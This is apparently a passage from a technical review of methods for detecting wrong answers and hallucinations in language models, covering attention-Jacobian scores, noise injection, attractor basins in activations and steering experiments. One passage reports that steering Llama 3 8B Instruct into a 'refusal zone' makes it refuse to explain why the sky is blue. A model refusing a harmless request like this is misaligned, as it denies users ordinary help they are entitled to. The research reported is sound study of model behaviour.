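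The bound was more useful for writing prompts. Liu and colleagues compared it with perplexity, which is low when the model gives the tokens of an answer high probability. Prompts chosen for low perplexity on the correct answer averaged 70% accuracy, and prompts refined with the bound averaged 72%. In the worst case under small changes to the prompt, accuracy was 40% for the first group and 65% for the second. Robustness improved a lot, but the refinement also optimized accuracy directly, using known answers, so the result doesn't show that the bound can identify a right answer when nobody knows it.

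### Inside attention

A transformer also uses a softmax in every attention head, to set the weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with which the head draws on earlier tokens. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how easily these weights would change. The Jacobian of the weights with respect to the scores behind them has diagonal entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is

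$$\operatorname{tr}(J)=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The trace is 0 if the head puts all its weight on one token, 0.18 for a 90/10 split between two tokens, and 0.99 for an even spread over 100 tokens. The HeadEntropy score averages this trace over all heads and over the tokens in a section of text. Unlike the Token Constraint Bound, it isn't determined by the output probabilities, so it could contain information that those probabilities don't.

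The trace also treats an even spread of probability differently from the Frobenius norm. For a softmax with 2,500 equal probabilities, the Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 0.02 but a trace of 0.9996, so the softmax looks stable by the norm but not by the trace.

Ostmeier and colleagues expect diffuse attention to go with wrong answers. They suggest that correct answers rest on associations that training has reinforced until the attention patterns behind them settled. Further training would barely alter a focused pattern, because it responds little to changes in its scores, but could still change a diffuse one a lot.

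They tested this on five checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the open model OLMo-2-1B. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, together with the correct answers. They ranked the examples by how much the probability of the correct answer had changed since the previous checkpoint. The top tenth counted as learned, the bottom tenth as unlearned, and the rest as a control group. In all four intervals between checkpoints, the trace of the learned examples fell relative to that of the control group, by 0.0035 on average, while the trace of the unlearned examples stayed close to that of the control group.

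The difference is statistically clear ($p=1.8\times10^{-12}$) but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also used only correct answers, and the argument doesn't rule out that a falsehood common in the training text could focus attention in the same way. Ostmeier and colleagues add that a real training update depends on the gradient that reaches each head, which they didn't measure.

As a detector of wrong answers, the score needs no training and almost no extra computation. Ostmeier and colleagues tried it on five models and five datasets, covering trivia, questions that combine several documents, medical exams, fact checking and competition mathematics. Its mean AUROC was 0.736. The other methods that need no training did worse on average:

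- 0.685 for the attention score, an existing statistic of the attention weights;
- 0.655 for the certainty, from 0 to 100, that the model states when asked;
- 0.646 for token entropy, the plain measure of output confidence;
- 0.597 for the mean of the final hidden states;
- 0.586 for the Lookback Lens, the share of attention that goes to the prompt and not to newly written text;
- 0.491 for the ICR score, which tracks how information flows into the residual stream.

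The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy | Stated certainty | Attention score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.708 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.613 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 | 0.501 |

HeadEntropy clearly leads on the three Qwen3 models. On Gemma it comes slightly behind the attention score and further behind ICR, which reaches 0.773 there but only 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B, far below chance. On Llama, HeadEntropy is barely better than guessing, and token entropy beats it by almost 0.19. Llama is the only one of the five models that doesn't write out its reasoning first, which may partly explain this. But Gemma does write out its reasoning, and HeadEntropy beats token entropy there by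 only 0.027.

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a classifier on the separate values for each head. On new questions from the same dataset, it reached 0.867, about the same as a classifier trained on hidden states (0.868). On a different dataset, it did no better than the simple average over heads. They compared HeadEntropy with token entropy but didn't combine the two, so it's unclear how much HeadEntropy would add to the output probabilities.

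### Disturbing the network

A more direct test is to disturb the network and see whether its answer changes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues do this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (2025) to find hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong. They add random noise to the activations in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, in roughly the top third of the layers. The model writes ten answers, each with different noise, and picks its tokens at random as usual. The score is the entropy of the ten final answers, which is zero if they all agree. For example, with only three answers to a math problem, two of them 3 and the other 4, the entropy would be 0.92 bits.

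Sampling tokens at random already produces some disagreement, which reflects the model's output probabilities. Adding noise approximates sampling from slightly different models that would fit the training data about equally well, so disagreement under noise suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. With Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, the entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from random token choice alone, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

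The following AUROCs compare the same score without and with noise. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
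| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain from adding noise is 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Because the two versions differ only in the noise, this is strong evidence that sensitivity inside the network provides information beyond the disagreement that ordinary sampling reveals. On GSM8K, making the choice of tokens more random by raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 hardly changed the AUROC, while adding noise at 0.8 improved it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger on math and common-sense questions because the model reasons through them in several steps, and the effects of the noise build up.

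For simple factual questions, using a better measure of confidence helped more than adding noise. Without noise, Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.793 on TriviaQA with predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens in the sampled answers and corrects for their length. Adding noise raised this only to 0.799. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt helped almost as much as noise on TriviaQA (0.783 against 0.785 for Llama-3.2-3B), but didn't help on GSM8K. Other researchers add noise to the token embeddings and measure how gradients respond. When the score is the entropy of the answers, it is zero whenever the model gives the same answer under every disturbance, whether that answer reflects knowledge or an entrenched error.

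Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, expect the opposite, that activations shift more around truthful answers. They give the model a question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true. Then they ask again after adding a sentence that changes the tone but not the content. They argue that the model starts out more confident in a truthful answer than in a hallucinated one, so its confidence can fall further when something obscures the evidence. Their score is one minus the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations with and without the added sentence, and they treat a high score as a sign that the answer is true.

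This doesn't necessarily contradict the noise experiments, which measure whether the model changes its answer, not how far its activations move while it assesses a fixed one. It also isn't strong evidence that activations move more for truthful answers, because Luo and colleagues trained their method to produce that pattern. They used 100 labeled answers to train two small networks, one that adjusts the added sentence and one that re-encodes the activations, with an objective that rewards large shifts for truthful answers and small shifts for false ones.

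With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method averaged an AUROC of 0.754 across four datasets, compared with 0.643 for perplexity, 0.673 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.717 for an ordinary linear probe trained on activations. Without the trained encoder, the method's average fell to 0.658, barely better than perplexity and worse than asking the model. Most of the method's advantage over confidence therefore comes from what the encoder learned from the labels rather than from the shift itself.

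### Over a whole answer

Disturbances can also grow as a model writes, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, include this growth in a bound on the risk of hallucination. They represent the meaning of each answer as a vector. Let $u^*$ be the correct answer, $u$ the answer that the model gives and $\bar u$ the average over all the answers it might give. By the triangle inequality,

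$$\lVert u^*-u\rVert \;\le\; \lVert u^*-\bar u\rVert+\lVert u-\bar u\rVert.$$

They call the first term data-driven, because it measures how wrong the model is on average, and the second reasoning-driven, which measures how far this answer strays from the average. Their upper limit on the second term is proportional to $e^{\beta T}-1$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $e^\beta$ is the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow per token. At 1% growth per token, a disturbance could be 2.7 times as large after 100 tokens and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. These are upper limits, and a real disturbance may well shrink.

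If a model always gives the same wrong answer, $u$ equals $\bar u$ and the second term is zero, so the whole error is in the first term, which depends on the unknown correct answer. Zeng and colleagues bound this term by the distance from $u^*$ to the nearest answer within the model's reach, multiplied by a factor that grows when the model's training doesn't match the task. This step relies on Céa's lemma, a theorem from numerical analysis under which certain approximate solutions are nearly as good as the best one available. Their stated assumptions, which mostly concern smoothness, don't imply that a language model's average answer is nearly the best it could give. The model that answered "hydrogen gas" after a preamble about a school project got the question wrong even though the right answer was within its reach.

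The bound is impractical to compute for a large model, so they replace it with a score:

$$\text{HalluGuard}=\det(K)+\log\sigma_{\max}-\log\kappa^2.$$

The matrix $K$ comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input would change the output for another. Its determinant stands for how well the model's representations cover the task. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a high ratio indicates instability. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a single step can stretch a disturbance. A large determinant and a large $\sigma_{\max}$ both raise the score, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, since the first should mean a lower risk of error and the second a higher one.

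The score still did well in tests. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source documents, it had an AUROC of 0.846 with the model QwQ-32B, compared with 0.739 for perplexity and 0.777 for the best competing method. In this test, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. When another language model judged correctness, the three values fell to 0.718, 0.608 and 0.661, so the lead over perplexity remained about 0.11. Zeng and colleagues also used the scores to choose between partial solutions while a model worked on competition math problems. HalluGuard raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.0%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity.

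HalluGuard therefore improves on plain confidence in these tests, but it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from sensitivity. Small projection layers, trained in advance, adjust the kernel before scoring, and Zeng and colleagues tested $\sigma_{\max}$ only in combination with $\kappa$. On math problems, this combination correlated more strongly with performance than the determinant did (0.88 against 0.42). On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test where factual errors matter more, the determinant had the stronger correlation (0.84 against 0.39).

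### When the Jacobian is an average

The lens that found *Texas* partway through the Dallas example also uses a Jacobian, but not as a measure of sensitivity. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which defines one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all token positions $t$ in them, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with how that prompt uses the concept, and averaging removes the prompt-specific part.

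But a local measure requires the second part. Every prompt shares the same $J_\ell$, so its norm is the same for right and wrong answers. Only the activation multiplied by the matrix differs between answers. Averaging can also hide sensitivity. If the derivative of an output is +3 on one prompt and −3 on another, the average is 0, although the output is highly sensitive on both.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to look for signs of doubt in these activations. The paper sorts words for uncertainty and certainty into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, it uses $J_\ell$ to find the directions in activation space that promote these words, then subtracts the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction. The four resulting directions define the U-Space. The paper's score,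 the U-Lens, is a measure of how well the activation at the end of the model's reasoning lines up with these directions, multiplied by the average entropy of the output probabilities during the reasoning.

Braun and colleagues found that the directions affect behavior: adding them to the activations made the model hesitate even on simple questions. They also tested whether the directions help detect errors, using four benchmarks and three reasoning models with 27 billion, 31 billion and about 24 billion parameters. The U-Lens had an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy alone. Response length in tokens alone reached 0.686, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

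They therefore sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC then fell to 0.52 for length, 0.66 for entropy and 0.69 for the U-Lens. Alignment with the uncertainty directions, without entropy, reached 0.67. It was worse than entropy on Qwen3.5 and better on Magistral, but the product of the two beat both on all three models. Adding the alignment to entropy therefore raises the AUROC by about 0.03. An entrenched error with no internal sign of doubt would still get a reassuring score.

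Correcting for length lowered the AUROC of TokUR, a method that does measure sensitivity, much more. TokUR makes four slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures the resulting uncertainty about each token of the response. Before the correction, its AUROC was 0.70, better than entropy's 0.67. Within groups of responses of similar length, it fell to 0.60, below entropy's 0.66. Length could also explain some of HeadEntropy's large lead on the Qwen3 models, since attention has more tokens to spread over in a long response, and Ostmeier and colleagues didn't include length among their baselines.

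## Do language model activations settle into basins of attraction?

A language model's activations have basins of attraction only if the later layers pull a displaced activation back. The standard example is a much simpler network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. That network can also settle firmly on patterns it was never trained to store.

### Recall in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each with the value +1 or −1. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as a black-and-white image with one unit per pixel. To store $p$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^p$, one sets the connection between each pair of units $i$ and $j$ to

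$$w_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu .$$

Two units get a positive connection if they mostly agree across the patterns and a negative one if they mostly disagree. No unit connects to itself.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy of it and updates its units one at a time. Each update sets unit $i$ to the sign of its field, $h_i=\sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, which is the weighted sum of the other units' values. Every flip lowers the network's energy, $E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}s_is_j$, by $2|h_i|$. Since the energy never rises and the number of states is finite, the network must eventually settle in an attractor, a state where every unit already has the sign of its field.

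A state's stability depends on its overlap with each stored pattern, $m_\mu=\frac1N\sum_j\xi_j^\mu s_j$. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for unrelated states and −1 for exact opposites. In a large network, the field on unit $i$ is approximately $h_i\approx\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu m_\mu$. If the network is in a stored pattern, the overlap is 1 with that pattern and near 0 with the others, so each unit's field is close to its current value and no unit flips.

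### Memories nobody stored

Now take three random stored patterns and give each unit the value that at least two of them have. One of the patterns disagrees with this majority vote only where the other two both oppose it, which happens at a quarter of the units. It agrees at the other three quarters, so its overlap with the vote is $\tfrac34-\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. The same goes for all three, and the field is

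$$h_i\approx\tfrac12\left(\xi_i^1+\xi_i^2+\xi_i^3\right).$$

The sum in brackets is ±3 where all three patterns agree and ±1 where they split two to one. The field is therefore ±1.5 or ±0.5, and it always has the same sign as the vote. No unit flips, so the network recalls the vote just as it would a stored pattern.

This works as long as the network doesn't store too many patterns. The other stored patterns add noise of about $\sqrt{(p-3)/N}$ to each field. With 10 patterns in 1,000 units, the noise is about 0.08, far too little to overturn a field of 0.5. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* that recall of the real patterns works up to about 0.14 patterns per unit, or 140 patterns in this network.

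In this case, the false memory can be identified by its energy, which is roughly $-\tfrac N2\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$, or $-\tfrac12N$ for a stored pattern and $-\tfrac38N$ for the vote. The vote lies in a shallower basin and tolerates less noise. But this test can't detect another false memory, the reverse of a stored pattern. Reversing every unit leaves all the products $s_is_j$ the same, so the reversed pattern has exactly the same energy and field strengths as the original. Depth is also an unreliable guide in networks that store more patterns per unit. Amit and colleagues found that the stored patterns are the lowest-energy states only below 0.05 patterns per unit.

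Newer networks, called dense associative memories, can hold far more patterns, and some also produce far more states that nobody stored. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each pattern a limited radius of influence $r$. A pattern at distance $d$ contributes $\max(0,\,1-d^2/r^2)$ to a sum, and the energy is low where the sum is high. If two patterns lie on a line at 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.8, the sum at each pattern is 1, because the other pattern is out of range. Halfway between them, each contributes 0.61, so the sum is 1.22. The network still recalls both patterns exactly, but it also has a third attractor at 0.5, deeper than the two stored ones. With a radius of 0.6, the sum at the midpoint would be only 0.61, and the new attractor would be the shallowest.

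Hoover and colleagues call these states emergent memories and prove that each is the average of a group of nearby stored patterns. In some of their experiments, the emergent memories outnumbered the stored patterns by orders of magnitude. When they stored encoded photographs and decoded the averages, they got plausible new images, though many were blurry. They distinguish emergent memories from classical spurious ones, which they associate with overloading, although the majority vote can occur without it. They also mention a possible parallel with hallucinations in language models, but this is only an analogy so far, since a language model doesn't come with a list of stored facts and an energy function.

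Attractors don't require an energy function. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) studied models that write by starting from random tokens and repeatedly revising the whole text. They replaced some of the tokens in a sentence at random and counted how many the model restored. A model with little training data restored its training sentences but altered sentences it had never seen. As the training data grew, models got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates were equal. Unseen sentences had therefore become attractors too. A good model should generalize in this way, but these sentences are attractors because they resemble the training text, and a false sentence can also resemble it.

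### A fixed number of layers

A Hopfield network applies the same update rule repeatedly until its state stops changing. An ordinary transformer applies each of its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, outputs its probabilities after 32 layers, whether or not the activation has stopped changing. Because there is no final resting state, researchers can only test whether a given stretch of layers brings neighboring activations closer together.

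The usual measure of such growth is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small disturbance grows per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that this limit doesn't exist in a transformer. They use finite-time Lyapunov exponents instead:

$$\chi_i(T)=\frac1T\log s_i(T),$$

where $s_i(T)$ is one of the factors (singular values) by which $T$ layers together stretch or shrink a disturbance. If a disturbance doubles over 16 layers, the exponent is 0.043. If it shrinks to a tenth, the exponent is −0.144.

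These exponents can be misleading. If one layer doubles disturbances in one direction and halves them in another, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer looks strongly unstable on its own, but together they leave disturbances unchanged. Activations also tend to get longer as they pass through the layers. If a disturbance grows by half while the activation doubles in length, the exponent is positive even though the disturbance has shrunk by a quarter relative to the activation.

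*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* gives the most detailed picture of what real layers do to small disturbances. It computes exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples and finds their eigenvalues, the factors by which a layer multiplies disturbances along certain directions. About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which means that the layer rotates disturbances as well as stretching or shrinking them. This is unremarkable, because a random matrix of the same size would have about 99%. Only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues in Llama's middle layers are expanding, so those layers shrink disturbances along most of these directions.

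It would be easy to conclude that the middle layers pull activations together, but eigenvalues can mislead. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue larger than 0.5, and yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is ten times as long. Matrices like this, whose special directions are far from perpendicular, are called non-normal, and the early and middle layers of trained models are strongly non-normal.

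Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers avoids this problem. The paper summarizes the product by its effective rank, which is 7 if seven directions respond equally and the rest not at all. Llama has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank is about 436 for its last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In OLMo it is about 326 before training and 42 after, so training causes much of this collapse. Removing the non-normal part of Llama's Jacobians while keeping their eigenvalues raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4.

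Most small nudges to an early activation have much less effect by the end of the network than nudges in a few sensitive directions. A model could therefore be robust to random nudges without having any basins, because a random nudge barely points in the sensitive directions. Evidence for basins has to show that the robustness depends on where the activation is.

### Plateaus around real activations

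In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) compared real activations with random vectors in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, just after the first layer, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed right away. A few sensitive directions that are the same throughout activation space can't explain this difference.

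They wrote that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on inputs unlike its training data. They also found that an activation left the plateau sooner when rotated toward another real activation than when rotated in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in that finding, because a follow-up study suggested that the choice of baseline explained much of it.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* gradually changes one prompt's activation into another's and tracks the model's output. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at an almost even rate, which suggests that both belong to one region. The regions seem to group activations by what the model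 will predict next. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became steeper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Gemma was an exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with their rotation method.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced where the plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, and the number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. A toy calculation shows how small shifts at each layer can add up to a sharp boundary. Let $t$ be the position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer moves it to $3t^2-2t^3$, a gentle S-curve. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.03, while a point that starts at 0.60 ends up at 0.97.

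The two also held parts of the network constant while they varied the activation. Freezing the output of the attention blocks made little difference, but freezing the output of the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus entirely. The Jacobian norm of the feed-forward blocks was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. They demonstrated this on example prompts rather than a large sample, so the work explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how common it is.

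### Is it error correction?

One theory is that plateaus exist because models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features must then share dimensions and interfere with one another, so the network has to suppress the resulting noise without erasing real signals. The network should therefore respond more to a change along a single feature than to a change of the same size spread over several.

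Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction with directions for wealth and gender. They modeled the response as a function of $\sum_i w_i|v_i|^p$, where $v_i$ is the size of the change along feature $i$. If $p=2$, the network doesn't treat mixtures of features specially, and if $p$ is larger, it suppresses them. The average $p$ was 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for concept directions, whose median was 2.30. The result held in six models, but the effect is modest. At $p=2.3$, a change split evenly between two equally sensitive features has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to leave the plateau. They acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause, such as general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return activations to the curved surface on which real ones lie.

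In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build realistic activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation as a sum of a few recognizable parts. These synthetic activations didn't have plateaus like those around real ones, so the features seem to leave out something that the later layers respond to.

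A more literal kind of correction occurs between neighboring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2. A full reversal would be −1, but even −0.1 would be extremely rare between random vectors with this many dimensions. In OLMo, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's reversal changed accordingly.

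This can't be the general cause of plateaus, since GPT-2 has plateaus but not the reversals. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting some of them, but the measurement doesn't show that the rejected features were wrong, so "correct" is too strong a word.

### Circles through activation space

The fullest study of basins in language models is a second Goodfire paper, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It compared natural activations, taken from random tokens in two large collections of text, with three kinds of synthetic activations. Norm-matched activations have realistic lengths but random directions. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation.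 Gaussian activations are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations.

To explore the space around an activation $x$, they followed a circle centered on the origin:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$ and $u$ is a perpendicular direction. Every point on the circle has the same length as $x$, and $\theta=0$ is $x$ itself. They passed all the points through one or more layers and studied the curve that came out. In some experiments they removed the preceding text, leaving only a start marker, so that attention had almost nothing to work with.

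They first measured norm growth, the length of each output divided by the length of its input. Natural activations sat in a wide zone of modest growth with higher growth on both sides, and at several layers they were on a small peak in the middle of this zone. Norm-matched activations were outside such zones. Gaussian and shuffled activations were inside but usually not on the peak, and at many layers their norm shrank. At the best layer for each model, norm growth alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. The AUROC varied widely by layer. For Qwen, it was 0.965 at layer 26, 0.621 at layer 4 and 0.478 at layer 36.

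As synthetic activations passed through further layers, their norm growth approached that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the network moves synthetic activations into more natural regions. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing attraction over time, but it doesn't show where the activations end up, because many different states can have the same norm growth.

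Next they measured the speed of the output curve, meaning how far the output moves per unit of angle. Where speed is low, the layers keep nearby points closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle. Natural, Gaussian and shuffled activations all lay in a low-speed zone with peaks about 90° away on either side, and speed at a single layer did not distinguish them.

The difference appeared when they drew the circle through two activations and followed it through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Between two natural activations there was usually a peak in speed, which they call a barrier. Two synthetic activations mostly shared a single low-speed zone. The height of the barrier, counted as zero when there was none, separated natural from synthetic pairs with these AUROCs on a fresh sample with 128 natural pairs:

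| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

This is strong evidence that trained layers treat natural activations differently, in a way that their means and covariances don't fully explain. "Basin" has a looser meaning here than in a Hopfield network, because low speed compared with the surroundings doesn't mean nearby points converge.

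The main limit for judging answers is that Finlayson and colleagues didn't compare true statements with false ones. Both text collections contain false sentences, and the activations from those sentences count as natural. We therefore can't infer from the AUROC of 0.996 against shuffled vectors whether *Austin* and *Houston* would look different. The barrier is also defined between two activations, so scoring a single answer would require choosing a second activation to compare it with.

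### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues also used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, to test whether basins affect what the model does. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for English and Chinese Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to the activation at an English token often makes the model continue in Chinese. They found two low-speed zones along the steering direction. The model's top prediction was English in one zone and Chinese in the other. They then chose the steering strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point in the Chinese zone.

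The table gives the share of top predictions that were Chinese and the share that were clearly in another language. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either group. Each column covers 10,000 tokens. Only Wikipedia text was available for tuning the fixed strength.

| How they set the strength | Wikipedia: Chinese / other | FineWeb: Chinese / other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% / 17.2% | 58.6% / 18.7% |
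| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% / 11.2% | 74.8% / 8.2% |
| Lowest speed in the basin | 69.1% / 10.6% | 77.9% / 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, known from the results | 79.1% / 4.4% | 82.4% / 3.9% |

The basin method beat the tuned strength by one percentage point of Chinese on Wikipedia and three on FineWeb, a collection of web text. These small but statistically significant gains show that the geometry contains usable information about what the model will do. Some of the gain may come from adjusting the strength token by token rather than from the basins, since no other method in the comparison did this without knowing the results.

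The other steering test concerned refusals. Llama 3 8B Instruct answers "Why is the sky blue?" and refuses "How do I poison someone?". Many tokens of its responses had two low-speed zones along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, with compliant responses in one zone and refusals in the other. Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first token's activation in the answer about the sky into the refusal zone. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal zone.

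That refusal is a mistake, and the model kept to it. Like those of the justified refusal, its activations were in the refusal zone, but most of the maps around them showed more than two zones. With only one example of each kind of refusal, we can't tell whether the extra zones come from the mistake, the steering or the difference between the two questions.

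## Do recalled facts and hallucinations occupy different basins?

Three papers apply the idea of basins to right and wrong answers but disagree about where the wrong ones lie. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) argues that each learned fact has a basin, and that a model hallucinates when a question has no basin. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) proposes that hallucinations fall into a basin around a default state, in which the model has lost track of the question. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that a hallucination has its own stable basin, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

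Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of a country that doesn't exist. If Liang and his co-authors are right, the activation ends up far from the activations for every capital the model knows. If there is a default state, it ends up near the activation for a prompt with almost no content, such as "Hello". If the hallucination has its own basin, the activation settles on a particular wrong answer and returns to it after a nudge.

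### Sixteen hundred invented facts

Liang and colleagues made up facts so they would know exactly which ones a model had learned. They gave 1,600 entities names like "E000836" and assigned each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them, so they could choose which part of the network would store the facts. The model learned all 1,600 codes in 8,260 steps when the additions were to the feed-forward blocks, but needed 30,620 steps when they were to the part of attention that selects earlier tokens. For the main reliability test, they stored the facts in the feed-forward blocks and trained with 53 wordings of the question.

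For each entity $i$, they averaged the final-layer activations over several standard wordings to get a reference point $m_i$, which they call a basin center. The geometric margin of an activation $h$ is its distance to the nearest of these points:

$$\delta(h)=\min_i \lVert h-m_i\rVert .$$

They measured it just before the model wrote the first digit. A small margin means that the activation resembles one for a known entity, so here a smaller margin is the better sign. The test had 450 questions:

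| Question | Number | Correct | Mean margin | Mean entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known entity | 200 | 100% | 22.0 | 0.000 |
| Known entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 34.9 | 0.000 |
| Known entity, conflicting code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 102.2 | 0.111 |
| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 133.1 | 0.382 |
| Unknown entity, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 149.8 | 0.486 |

The margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for output entropy. This small gap matters to anyone who needs to catch every error, because about 13% of the hallucinations about unknown entities had almost no entropy. An entropy cutoff strict enough to catch them all would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers about known entities, while a margin cutoff would reject none.

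The margin stayed low for wordings the model had never seen in training, so it doesn't depend on the model recognizing an exact prompt. But apart from the questions with a conflicting code, the right answers were all about entities from the training data, and the wrong ones were all about new entities. The margin may therefore measure familiarity rather than correctness. If the training data had contained a wrong code for E000836, the model would have learned it just as well, and its activation would presumably have been just as close to a reference point.

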